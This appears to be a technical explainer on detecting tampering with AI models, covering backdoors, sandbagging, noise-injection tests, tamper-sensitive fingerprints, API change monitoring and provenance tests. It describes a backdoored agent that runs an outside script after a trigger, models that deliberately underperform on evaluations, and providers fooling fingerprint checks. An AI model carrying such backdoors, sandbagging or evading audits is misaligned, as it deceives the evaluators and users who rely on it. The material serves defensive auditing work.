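# Detecting Model Tampering from Confidence Shifts under Internal Perturbation

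## What tampering is and what a perturbation test measures

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of stored numbers. Model tampering is any change to those numbers, or to the training that produced them, that the model's owner or user did not authorize. Some proposed checks for tampering disturb the network from inside, for instance by adding random noise to the stored numbers or switching off some of its parts, and compare its confidence or test scores before and after. An altered model may respond to the disturbance differently from an unaltered one. No single established method of this type works for every kind of tampering. The evidence comes from related work on hidden triggers in image classifiers and language models, models that underperform on purpose, and test inputs for which a model's outputs change when the model is slightly altered.

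### Inside a model

The stored numbers are the *weights*, or parameters. A neuron, the basic unit of the network, takes in numbers, combines them using its weights, and passes the result to the next layer. A large language model has billions of weights, stored in files that anyone with access can copy or edit. When the model runs, the weights stay fixed, and each layer produces intermediate results, called *activations*, that change with the input. A tester can disturb either the weights or the activations.

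The model's last step is to compute its *output probabilities*. An image classifier computes one probability per class and reports the class with the highest. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. *Confidence* is the probability a model assigns to its chosen answer or next token. High confidence doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since a model can assign a probability of 0.99 to a wrong one.

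Training sets a model's weights. According to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, a language model is typically pre-trained on a huge quantity of raw internet text, then fine-tuned on a smaller, cleaner set of ideal responses, then trained by reinforcement learning that rewards the outputs people prefer. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller body of data, and companies also use it to adapt other organizations' models to their own purposes. So a model may pass through several organizations before anyone uses it, and its weights can differ from the original model's for legitimate reasons, both of which make it harder to audit.

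### Three cases of tampering

In *TamperNN*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) count any action on a model's weights as an attack if neither the model's creator nor its operator performed it. Their motivating example is a face-recognition model that other researchers had retrained to respond to a hidden pattern. Its accuracy on the original test data fell by only 2.35% on average, so the change would have been hard to notice in ordinary use.

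A newer attack needs no retraining. In November 2026, TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* described how Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, changed 10 neurons in a language model with eight billion parameters. He chose neurons that rarely activate in normal use and rewired them so that a particular input would make the model output chosen tokens. Anthropic's Claude worked out much of the technique. Running as an agent assigned to fix a web server, the model behaved normally for three turns. When the server then returned a "connection refused" error, the model issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script.

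Hidden behaviour of this sort is a *backdoor*, or trojan, and the input pattern that activates it (here, the error message) is the *trigger*. The supplier, or anyone upstream of the supplier, can plant a backdoor before the customer receives the model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, lists three routes: poisoning the training data, editing the weights directly, and building the flaw into the network's architecture. In one experiment the report cites, poisoning just 0.1% of the pre-training data had effects that outlasted later alignment training for three of the four goals the attackers tried. NIST also notes cases where backdoors in a pre-trained model survived the customer's own fine-tuning. Backdoors in coding agents can do immediate damage. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and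 colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to an attacker's code running on the victim's machine.

Reese and colleagues report that experiments with the programme's detectors on models from public repositories found no coordinated attacks. Most publicly known cases of tampering are demonstrations, such as PoisonGPT, in which researchers used a look-alike name to try to trick people into downloading a doctored model. This is mildly reassuring, though the detectors could have missed attacks they weren't able to recognise.

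The remaining case is a model that does worse on tests than it could. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2024) defines *sandbagging* as strategic underperformance during an evaluation. The strategy may come from the developer or the model itself. A developer has a motive to sandbag if a high score on, say, hazardous biology would bring restrictions on deployment. Researchers study the problem with *password-locked models*, which they fine-tune to hide an ability unless a password appears in the prompt.

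When a developer trains a model to fail a safety test, the training is tampering in the sense that the regulator or customer relying on the test did not authorize it, even though the developer did. The developer can also get the same low score without changing the weights, by instructing the model to answer badly. Detecting this instructed sandbagging is useful, but it does not show that the model was modified.

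### The two questions an auditor may ask

An auditor who approved a model last month can check whether the deployed copy is still that model by comparing it with the original. If the auditor has both files, they can compare the files' hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. Comparing the weights one by one would also show which weights changed, and would expose even the 10-neuron edit. If the deployed copy sits on a device or behind a web service, the auditor can still send it chosen inputs and compare its answers with the original's recorded answers.

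Such a comparison tests whether a model has changed, not whether the change is harmful. Le Merrer and Trédan test their method against backdoors, but also against compression, fine-tuning and quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. Someone may compress, fine-tune or quantize a model for innocent reasons.

The other question is whether an unknown model has something hidden in it, when there is no original to compare it with. The auditor in *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), a work on finding and erasing backdoors, has none of the original training data, does not know what a trigger would look like, cannot set the backdoor off, and cannot assume that one exists. A hash doesn't help, because a file that the supplier backdoored before delivery will still match the supplier's published hash. The auditor can only check whether the model behaves like clean models of its type,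 which requires some idea of how much clean models vary.

Many real audits fall in between, as when a company receives a fine-tuned model and knows which public base model it came from. The base can serve as a *reference model*, one the auditor trusts to be untampered, but fine-tuning is supposed to change the model, so a difference between the two does not by itself show tampering. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the auditor also has a few clean fine-tunes of the same base (five is enough), which show how ordinary training changes the weights. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), the auditor has neither clean fine-tunes nor access to the weights. The auditor gives the base and the fine-tuned model the same prompts, across a fixed set of candidate tasks, and compares their next-token probabilities to find which task an attacker poisoned.

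### What each level of access permits

People usually sort access into white-box (weights and activations), black-box (inputs and outputs only) and grey-box (anything in between), but papers define grey-box differently. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) use the term for access that includes output probabilities and some activations. Tice and colleagues use it for permission to modify the weights without seeing their values. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means having the logs, prompts and tool records around a model, but not its internals. An auditor whose contract promises "grey-box access" could get any of these, so it is safer to specify what the access includes.

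| Access | What the auditor can do | Tests it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Copy, compare, edit and run the model | Hash and weight comparison, noise in the weights, removal of neurons, and everything below |
| Activations | Record intermediate results, or change them mid-run | Noise in the activations, switching off neurons or layers, a search for neurons with unusual activity |
| Output probabilities | See how likely the model rates each label or next token | Confidence under changed inputs, comparison of probabilities with a reference model |
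| Text or labels only | Send inputs and read answers | Comparison with answers on record, test scores, ordinary probing |

An *internal perturbation* is a deliberate, controlled change to a model's weights or activations during a test, rather than to its input. It therefore belongs to the top two rows, and the auditor needs permission to change the weights or activations as well as read them. The auditor can score answers as right or wrong from text alone, but also needs output probabilities to measure the confidence shift, which is the drop in the model's average confidence in its original answer under perturbation.

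An auditor can be allowed to change a model's weights without having a copy of them. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that let outsiders use some grey-box and white-box tools while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In principle, a developer could offer a noise test this way. The auditor would then have to trust the developer to add the noise honestly and to the right model, which is awkward if the developer is under suspicion.

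An auditor with access to the weights can also look for tampering without running the model. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gave frontier language models the plaintext weights of small language models and asked them to pick out a poisoned one without executing any code. OpenAI's Astra flagged a model poisoned during its original training in all 10 runs, but flagged a model poisoned through later fine-tuning in only 7 of 10. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open-weight model, succeeded in 23 of 28 runs on the model poisoned during training and 8 of 21 on the fine-tuned one. The gap makes sense because the fine-tuned model differs from the clean one only by small changes spread across all the weights. The test used small models, whereas most auditors will face large fine-tuned ones.

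In practice, outsiders mostly get the black-box access in the bottom row, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Charnock and colleagues point out that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors. They also report that external evaluators had only one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers have a reason to withhold even output probabilities, because outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's size and architecture. In one sign of change, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, with scoped rules of access. They will study whether models subvert their own alignment or control, and the announcement doesn't mention tests for tampering.

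### Why a disturbance might separate planted behaviour from the rest

A model's general abilities come from an enormous amount of training on varied data. A planted behaviour usually comes from much less: a small set of poisoned examples, a short fine-tune, or a few edited neurons. The two may well differ in how well they survive damage, but this alone doesn't tell us which would survive better.

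One guess is that the planted behaviour is more fragile. Tice and colleagues base their noise test for sandbagging on this idea. They reason that noise should almost never substantially improve a model that is already doing its best, but in a sandbagging model it will sometimes break the mechanism that holds the score down while leaving much of the underlying ability intact. A score that rises when noise is added would therefore be a sign of sandbagging.

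There is also a reasonable argument for the opposite. A trigger has to work reliably whatever else is in the input, so an attacker trains it to override everything around it. Reese and colleagues describe STRIP, a defence for image classifiers that blends the input with other images and looks for predictions that don't change. The same survey describes a defence for language models that masks random parts of the input and treats unusual sensitivity as suspicious, since masking part of a trigger can disable it. Both methods disturb the input rather than the network, so their results may not apply to internal perturbation, but they show that whether a behaviour is fragile or robust depends on what the tester disturbs. The planted behaviour may also be separate from the model's normal behaviour. Fine-Pruning, another defence in the survey, relies on the observation that backdoor neurons often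 activate independently of the neurons that do the normal work, so a defender can remove them. *Ablation* means switching off a neuron or a layer to see what changes.

There are arguments for expecting tampering to change a model's response in either direction, so an auditor who counts any odd response as suspicious can explain every outcome and will learn nothing. To make the hypothesis testable, the auditor needs to specify beforehand the kind of tampering, the perturbation, and the direction in which tampered models should differ from comparable untampered ones. That difference should also be larger than the differences among untampered models.

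Most basically, the test could fail because the hidden behaviour may not be running when the model is perturbed. A sandbagging model underperforms on the questions the auditor asks, so noise can disrupt that behaviour, but a backdoored model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so perturbing it on clean inputs may measure only its ordinary abilities. The test could also fail because untampered models differ from one another. Reese and colleagues found that models often learn exploitable shortcuts from their training data without any attacker involved, such as always associating cows with grass, and these "natural trojans" can look much like planted ones. Legitimate fine-tuning might also change how a model responds to perturbation.

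The auditor first picks a check that suits the question and the access available. If the question is whether two models are identical and both files are available, a hash comparison is enough. For a perturbation test, the auditor disturbs the model at several strengths, with repeated random draws because a single draw can mislead. The auditor then measures confidence or test scores, keeping all other conditions the same. The auditor should set the alarm threshold using models there is good reason to trust, before seeing the suspect model's result. If the suspect model crosses the threshold, someone still has to find the cause, which may be a trigger, a suppressed ability or a colleague's undocumented fine-tune.

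## Checking a model against a known original

### When a hash is enough

An auditor who has the suspect model's weights and a trusted hash of the original only has to hash the weights and check that the two hashes match. The trusted hash must not come from the supplier of the suspect file, since a supplier who had altered the file could provide a hash of the altered version.

A mismatch is harder to interpret, because converting the file to another format or quantizing the model changes the hash completely even if nobody has tampered with it. The auditor can sometimes get around this by applying the same conversion to the original and comparing the results, provided the conversion gives the same output every time.

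A file hash fails altogether when someone else runs the model. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) considers a customer who uploads a model to a cloud provider. A dishonest provider can keep the original file, hash it whenever the customer asks, and serve an altered model to everyone. Some newer schemes tie the hash to the computation. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes TOPLOC, in which the provider commits to hashes of the model's activations so that a validator can later detect a swapped model or a change in precision. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to provide a proof, checkable on an ordinary computer, that a particular response came from the weights the provider committed to. These schemes need the provider's cooperation, and without it an auditor can only send inputs and examine the outputs.

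Most ordinary inputs are useless for this, since a backdoored model answers them normally. The auditor needs a *tamper-sensitive fingerprint*, a set of inputs chosen so that the outputs change when the weights change even slightly. (A provenance fingerprint has the opposite purpose: it should survive modification, so that it shows which model another descends from.)

### Why some inputs reveal a small change

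Suppose a model has weights W and someone changes them by d, a list with one entry per weight. For a small change, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the effect on output number i for an input x:

f_i(W + d, x) ≈ f_i(W, x) + g_i(x) · d

Here g_i(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, a list of how fast the output changes as each weight changes. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. If a single weight changes by 0.01, the output changes by about 0.001 for an input whose gradient for that weight is 0.1, which is too little to notice, and by about 0.1 for an input whose gradient is 10.

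The auditor doesn't know d in advance. But if the change points in a random direction among n weights, the square of the output's movement is on average ‖g_i(x)‖² ‖d‖² / n, where the double bars mean the length of a list. So inputs with a large gradient norm are the best general-purpose detectors. He and colleagues define an input's sensitivity as the sum of the squared norms over all the outputs:

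S(x) = ‖g_1(x)‖² + ‖g_2(x)‖² + … + ‖g_r(x)‖²

This only works on average, and attackers do not choose their changes at random. To first order, a change perpendicular to the gradient does not affect the output.

To build a fingerprint, He and colleagues start with an ordinary photograph and calculate how S would change with each pixel. They nudge the pixels in the direction that raises S, clip them to the valid range of 0 to 255, and repeat up to 1,000 times, stopping early if the image drifts too far from the photograph. To keep the calculation manageable, they count only the weights in the network's last layer. Then they record the original model's answers.

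One such image can miss a change because some neurons are inactive. If a neuron outputs zero for an image, the weights leading out of it don't affect the answer, and their gradient is also zero. He et al. therefore generate 100 candidate images and pick a few one at a time, each time choosing the image that activates the most neurons not yet covered. In one face-recognition model, ten images together activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons.

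He and colleagues counted a test as successful when the altered model gave at least one image a different label than the original did. For a backdoored face-recognition model, one image was enough 94.1% of the time and two were enough 99.8% of the time. For a traffic-sign model that an attacker had retrained to misread stop signs, two fingerprint images almost always caught the change, while two ordinary images caught it 10.6% of the time. Compression was harder to detect. When they stored an image classifier's weights in 8 bits instead of 32, one image caught the change only about half the time, though ten caught it 99.96% of the time. If the model returned its top three labels instead of one, a single image always caught it.

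They also varied the share of weights changed, adding random noise to between 0.1% and 80% of the weights of a one-layer network that recognises 40 faces. With 1% of the weights changed, the fingerprints detected the change in more than 95% of cases. This figure is not a reliable guide to large models, because the network was tiny and Papailiopoulos's ten-neuron edit changed far less than 1% of a language model's weights. The neurons he edited also rarely activated, and an input that leaves a neuron inactive can't reveal a change to the weights leading out of it.

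### Inputs near a decision boundary

Many services return only a label, which can hide a large change in the probabilities. If an altered model's confidence in "cat" drops from 0.95 to 0.75, the label is still "cat". Le Merrer and Trédan designed TamperNN for this situation. They look for inputs, which they call markers, near a *decision boundary*, where two classes tie for the highest probability, because a slight shift there is enough to change the label.

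They propose several ways to find markers. One generates random inputs unlike any real data. Another makes small changes to an input until it is close to a boundary. A third adds random noise to every weight in the owner's copy of the model and keeps the inputs whose labels flip most easily, in the hope that they will also flip after a real attack. This third method uses internal perturbation only to choose the test inputs, so the owner never has to perturb the suspect model.

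Boundaries also differ in how sharply the probabilities change across them. *SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) looks for steep boundaries by adjusting an image until the model's raw scores for its top few classes are large and nearly equal. Near-equal scores put the image at a boundary, and large scores are meant to make it steep. The method also spreads the chosen images across different parts of the boundary.

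*The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) compared SDBF with four other methods on 270 altered image classifiers. The alterations included backdoors, fine-tuning of the last layer, flipped bits, quantization and pruning (setting some weights to zero). SDBF's images changed label 42 percentage points more often than ordinary images did. The gap was 39 points for IBSF, a related method that looks for places where several classes tie, and 6 points for the gradient-based method that grew out of VerIDeep.

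That is a poor result for a method whose inventors reported detection above 99%. The comparison isn't exact, since the version Hoque and colleagues tested maximises a somewhat different quantity. Still, the gap makes sense when the auditor sees only labels, because a large gradient means that the output will move, but not necessarily far enough to change the label. Hoque and colleagues also found that a provider who knows the fingerprinting method can usually recognise the test images and answer them from a saved copy of the original model.

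### Fingerprints for language models

An image classifier normally gives the same image the same label every time, so any changed label is evidence of a changed model. A language model usually picks its next token at random according to its probabilities, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. An untouched model can therefore give different answers to the same prompt.

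*ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by storing, for each fingerprint prompt, the 50 tokens that the original model rates most likely to begin its answer. It flags the suspect model as tampered if the model's answer begins with any other token.

To find sensitive prompts, Bai and colleagues again look for large gradients, but searching for these directly is slow in a model with billions of weights. They instead look for prompts that produce large activations going into the last layer. That layer computes each token's score by multiplying its weights by the activations it receives and adding up the results, so the gradient of the score with respect to a weight is the matching activation. The researchers also argue, with a proof that rests on some assumptions about the network, that when one layer is sensitive to an input, the others tend to be too. The search for one prompt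 on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model took about five minutes, compared with 17 minutes using the full gradient.

Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, choose prompts differently. They look for a prompt where the original model is nearly certain of its next token, but where that certainty would change quickly if the weights changed. They measure uncertainty by the entropy H, which is low when one token has almost all the probability, and search for prompts that maximise

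‖gradient of H with respect to the weights‖ − λH

where λ sets how much they value certainty. They then send each prompt up to 100 times and apply two checks. The first raises an alarm if a token outside the recorded set turns up too early. The second looks at how often each token appears. Changing the temperature turns the original probabilities p_i into new ones proportional to p_i^β, for some number β, so Hu and colleagues find the β that fits best and test whether the remaining mismatch is too large to be chance. This way a provider who merely lowers the temperature shouldn't set off the alarm.

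Both groups tested five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates among the five models when the auditor uses a single fingerprint. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

| Change to the model | ESF, one fingerprint | RESF, one fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
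| Harmless fine-tuning, all weights | 72–100% | 75–88% |
| Backdoor fine-tuning, all weights | 76–100% | 76–89% |
| Harmless fine-tuning, LoRA | 56–80% | 32–64% |
| Backdoor fine-tuning, LoRA | 63–87% | 35–55% |
| Quantization to 8 bits | 43–66% | 38–82% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 56–81% | 62–86% |

With five fingerprints, the detection rate was at least 99.2% for ESF and 96.4% for RESF. In these tests, the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, 500 of which contained the trigger. The fingerprint prompts work without the trigger because they detect the change in the weights rather than the backdoor itself. Neither group tested an edit as small as ten neurons.

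ESF looks like the better method on most of these figures, and it needs one query per fingerprint where RESF may need 100, but it depends on the provider's sampling settings. ESF produced no false alarms when the untouched model sampled from its 50 most likely tokens or fewer. When the model could sample from 100, a single fingerprint gave a false alarm 11.2% of the time, and five gave one 2.8% of the time. The lower figure for five is odd, because Bai and colleagues flag a model if any one fingerprint fails, so more fingerprints should mean more false alarms. Hu and colleagues report single-fingerprint false positive rates between 0.2% and 1.5%, rising to 2.1% for one model that they recorded at a temperature of 0.7 and then ran at 1.0.

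### How many fingerprints are enough

Suppose each fingerprint independently catches a given change with probability 0.4. Eight fingerprints all miss it with probability 0.6⁸, or about 0.017, so at least one catches it with probability about 0.98. In general, s independent fingerprints that each succeed with probability p catch a change with probability 1 − (1 − p)^s. Le Merrer and Trédan use this formula to work out how many markers an owner needs. Reaching 99% takes seven fingerprints if p is 0.5 and 459 if p is 0.01.

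The fingerprints are probably not independent. Some changes are harder to detect than others, so if one fingerprint misses a change, the next will probably miss it too. In the extreme case, every fingerprint detects the same 40% of changes, so using eight is no better than using one.

The results for ESF show a milder version of this. On the smallest Qwen model, with a backdoor trained into the last three layers, one fingerprint detected the change 47.6% of the time. If detections were independent, two fingerprints would succeed 72.5% of the time, but two picked at random succeeded 61.6% of the time. Bai and colleagues raised the rate to 88.2% by picking prompts whose activations were as far apart as possible. An auditor can therefore exceed the rate predicted by independence by choosing fingerprints that catch changes the others miss. But the auditor can't assume that a success rate measured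 on one kind of change holds for a change an attacker has designed to be hard to detect.

### Watching a model behind an API

The methods described so far require the original weights to build the fingerprints. Someone who rents a commercial language model through an API (an interface for sending a model requests over the internet) doesn't have those weights. They can still record the model's answers today and compare them with its answers next month.

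Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, test whether a model has changed by sending it the single letter "x". They request one output token and the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, because the provider's servers process many users' requests together and spread them over different hardware. So they collect several samples in each of two periods, average each token's log probability for each period, and take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. To see whether this difference could be due to chance, they shuffle the samples between the periods many times and count how often the shuffled data give a difference at least as large.

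The single-letter test was tried on 290 altered versions of five open-weight models, some fine-tuned, some pruned and some with random noise added to the weights. Its AUC, the probability that it rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions. Guessing would score 0.5. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with the single-letter test and $332 with the algebra questions.

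LoRA fine-tuning was the hardest change to detect for every method tested, which may be because it changes the weights so little. To first order, the output moves in proportion to the size of the weight change, and in one small model a single step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

The main limitation is access to log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues tried endpoints (each is one model as served by one provider) on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and only 23% of the working ones returned log probabilities. A follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the output tokens. The paper, whose authors include Le Merrer and Trédan, applies the decision-boundary idea to language models.

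At a temperature of zero, a language model should always pick its most likely token. If two tokens are tied, the answer varies between requests, and a tiny change in the weights can break the tie so that the model always picks the same one. The paper proves that as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become almost undetectable on prompts with a single top token, and extremely easy to detect on nearly all prompts with a tie. Exact ties would be extremely rare if computers didn't store numbers with limited precision, which makes ties common enough to find by trial and error. The researchers send very short random prompts three times each and keep the ones that get more than one answer. Using five such prompts, they reached an AUC of 0.9 for about $2 a year. The best competing method that also used only output tokens needed $67 to reach 0.88.

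These tests pick up real changes. Over more than four months, the log-probability test flagged 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, whose users might expect the weights to stay the same. In a separate 23-day run, the tied-token test flagged 8 of 53 endpoints. In one case, the provider, Together AI, had announced in its public changelog that it was redirecting requests for a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different model. Most of the other changes are unconfirmed, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

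Other monitoring methods are more convenient but less sensitive. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses one fixed set of ordinary-language prompts for every endpoint, which avoids searching for new ties whenever a model changes. *KBF* (2026) tests only whether one model has been replaced by another. It uses questions at the edge of the original model's knowledge, which that model consistently answers in a way other models don't. It caught all 155 substitutions in its test and raised no false alarms on 16 unchanged endpoints. But replacing a model is a much bigger change than fine-tuning it, and smaller changes may not show up in ordinary text. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, a simple text classifier easily detected 8-bit quantization of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but did no better than guessing on the 8-billion-parameter version.

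### What a detected change leaves open

He and colleagues acknowledge that VerIDeep can't tell a malicious change from a harmless update, so a customer who updates a model has to make new fingerprints. Outputs can also change when the weights haven't. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, lists undocumented ways that honest providers alter a model's outputs, such as default system prompts and repetition penalties. *DiFR* (2025) compares a provider's output tokens with those of a trusted copy of the same model. Even with that copy, a high score can come from either heavy quantization or a different chat template, the formatting that a provider wraps around the user's message.

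Asking the provider may not help. When Chauvin and colleagues wrote to four companies about suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. A provider may not even know about a change. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to one model.

The table of detection rates for language models also shows that ESF and RESF detected harmless fine-tuning about as often as fine-tuning that planted a backdoor. An auditor who thought before the test that nine in ten changes to deployed models were harmless should therefore still think roughly that after an alarm.

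## Fingerprints and watermarks that identify a model's origin

A provenance fingerprint, unlike a tamper-sensitive one, is meant to survive fine-tuning, so that the owner still has evidence of copying if someone fine-tunes a stolen model and releases it under a new name. It relies on a property the model already has. A *weight watermark* serves the same purpose, but the owner embeds it in the weights and can read it later.

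A match shows that one model descends from another, but it is almost no evidence about sabotage, because a backdoored fine-tune of Llama descends from Llama too. Still, if a supplier claims that a model is a fine-tune of a particular public model, a failed match suggests that it isn't. If the supplier won't name the base model, a match can identify it and give the auditor a possible reference model. If researchers have already found a backdoor in the base, its descendants need checking too, since backdoors can survive fine-tuning.

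### A fingerprint taken from the weights

An obvious way to test whether one model was derived from another is to compare their weights position by position, but a thief can defeat this test without retraining the model. For example, the thief can reorder the neurons in one layer and reorder the next layer's weights to match. The outputs stay exactly the same, but the weights no longer line up with the original's. The thief can also flip the signs of weights or multiply them by a constant, as long as a later part of the network undoes the change.

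*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a comparison that ignores these rearrangements. It uses the *embeddings*, which turn each token into a list of numbers, and the *query* and *key* matrices, which determine how much each token's processing draws on earlier tokens. The paper argues, partly with proofs, that a thief who wants to keep the model working can change these weights only by rescaling them, reordering them, flipping signs, and rotating the query and key matrices.

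The first step undoes the reordering and the sign flips. Each position in the embedding lists gives a column with one number per token. Using only the tokens that both models share, the method calculates the cosine similarity between every column of one model and every column of the other, which is 1 for columns that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. A standard algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing of columns with the highest total similarity, ignoring signs. The pairing gives the reordering, and a negative similarity within a pair indicates a sign flip.

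The second step applies that pairing to the query and key matrices and compares them using *centered kernel alignment* (CKA). For a matrix X, CKA starts from XXᵀ, the table of dot products between every pair of rows. Rotating all the rows together doesn't change their dot products, so two matrices that differ only by a rotation have the same table. CKA measures how closely two such tables agree, regardless of scale. The final score is the average CKA over the query and key matrices in every layer.

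The CKA score depends heavily on which version is used. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an ordinary CKA of 0.976, out of a possible 1, for two unrelated random matrices with 200 rows and 8,192 columns. A corrected version, of the kind AWM uses, gave 0.001.

Zeng and colleagues tested AWM on 150 pairs of models. Ninety were unrelated. The other 60 were a base model and a descendant, with ten pairs for each of six kinds of further training or restructuring:

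- supervised fine-tuning
- continued pre-training, on up to 5.5 trillion tokens
- reinforcement learning
- extension to images, audio or video
- pruning, here the removal of whole layers or neurons
- upcycling, which copies parts of a model to build a larger one

AWM separated the related pairs from the unrelated ones perfectly, taking under 30 seconds per comparison on one consumer graphics card. Unrelated models were never more than 1.5% similar, while 16 descendants of Llama 2 were all at least 96.6% similar to their base. The related model closest to the unrelated range was a one-billion-parameter Llama that Meta had pruned from a much larger model. Its similarity was about 4%, which is 12 standard deviations above the unrelated average.

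Even with zero errors in 90 unrelated pairs, the actual false positive rate could be up to about 3%. The pairs also aren't independent, since each model appears in nine of them. The size of the gap between the two groups is better evidence than the error count.

AWM's high scores are a problem for an auditor looking for tampering. AWM gives the Llama 2 base model and Meta's own chat version a similarity score of 99.93%, even though the two behave very differently. It also ignores the feed-forward layers, which contain most of what people call a language model's neurons, so a ten-neuron edit there, like the one Papailiopoulos made, would not change the score.

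### Tests that give a probability

Someone has to decide how high a similarity score must be to suggest that two models are related. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, instead calculate a p-value, which is the probability of a similarity at least as large as the one observed if the two models had started training from independent random weights.

The calculation relies on the fact that the order of neurons in a new network is arbitrary. The starting weights are random, and ordinary training applies the same rule to every neuron. If the neurons had started in a different order, training would have produced the same model with its neurons in that order. So every shuffled version of the finished model was as likely to occur as the real one. The researchers shuffle one model's neurons T times and count how many of the shuffled copies resemble the other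 model at least as closely as the real one does. If k of them do, then

p = (1 + k) / (T + 1)

For unrelated models, the real order of the neurons is statistically no different from a shuffled one, so p is equally likely to take any of its possible values. If one model descends from the other, neurons in the same position still resemble each other, and shuffling destroys the resemblance.

With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't go below 0.01. To get smaller p-values with little compute, Zhu and colleagues pair each neuron with its closest counterpart in the other model, test whether the pairing keeps the neurons in order, and combine the results from all the layers.

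The test was run on 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 7B, which form 210 pairs, 69 of them related. It identified all 69, many with p-values too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. One of the models was Llemma, which had 750 billion tokens of training beyond Llama 2.

The p-values are exact only if the starting weights and the training don't depend on a neuron's position. Only one of the two models has to meet this condition, so developers can rely on what they know about their own model without trusting the other model's supplier. Exact p-values control only the rate of false accusations, so a thief can still escape detection by shuffling the neurons after fine-tuning.

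Zhu and colleagues therefore add a second test. In many language models, each feed-forward neuron combines the outputs of two matrices, and a thief who shuffles one matrix has to shuffle the other in the same way to keep the model working. The researchers match the two models' neurons twice, once using each matrix, and check whether the two matchings agree. The test works even when the models have different architectures. Its values are not guaranteed to be exact p-values, but on the 141 unrelated pairs they were spread about as evenly as true p-values would be. The researchers then tried to fool the test by replacing each of the 32 feed-forward layers of a Llama 2 fine-tune, one at a time, with a new layer trained from random weights to imitate the old one. The test still identified the new layers as related to Llama 2.

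Both tests concern only a model's starting weights. A model trained from new random weights on another model's outputs therefore counts as independent, even if it learned a hidden behaviour from those outputs.

In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for traces of a model's starting weights in its outputs. Even before training, a model's random weights make some tokens more likely than others. Which tokens are more likely depends on the random seed, the number used to generate the weights. Training hides most of this pattern, leaving a correlation of about 0.006 that is visible only over thousands of random inputs.

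To test whether two models share an origin, the researchers feed random inputs to both and list the outputs that each model rates lowest on average. For each output on both lists, they rank the inputs by how highly each model rates that output in response, then measure how well the two models' rankings agree. Finally, they test whether the agreement is higher than random numbers would produce.

SeedPrints could tell apart small models that were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their seeds. It also linked a model to its parent after further training on computer code, where four earlier methods failed. On a benchmark of 58 models it had an AUC of 0.992, about the same as the two best earlier methods. But its p-values are less reliable than those of Zhu and colleagues, because two unrelated language models might agree slightly more than random numbers do. The signal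 also weakens with further training. The p-value was about 10⁻⁹⁶ for a Llama 2 descendant trained on 370 million more tokens, and 0.002 for one trained on 500 billion more, not far below the threshold of 0.01.

### Fingerprints taken from activations

Restructuring a model can make its weights hard to compare with the original's, so some methods give both models the same prompts and compare their activations. But unrelated models often have similar activations. When Tang and colleagues compared seven unrelated models using the corrected CKA, the similarities ranged from 0.61 to 0.80. The same architectures with random weights averaged 0.46, so training must account for much of the similarity, perhaps because the models learn from similar data. REEF, an earlier fingerprint based on CKA, would have linked all seven because it treats any similarity above 0.5 as a sign of common origin.

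Their own method, TrFP, looks at how the activations change from layer to layer. Let h_l be the activations for the last token of a prompt after l layers, and let d_l = h_{l+1} − h_l be the change that the next layer makes. For each prompt and layer, TrFP records three numbers:

- the relative size of the change, ρ_l = ‖d_l‖ / ‖h_l‖
- the difference from the layer before, ρ_l − ρ_{l−1}
- the total distance from the start, ‖h_{l+1} − h_0‖

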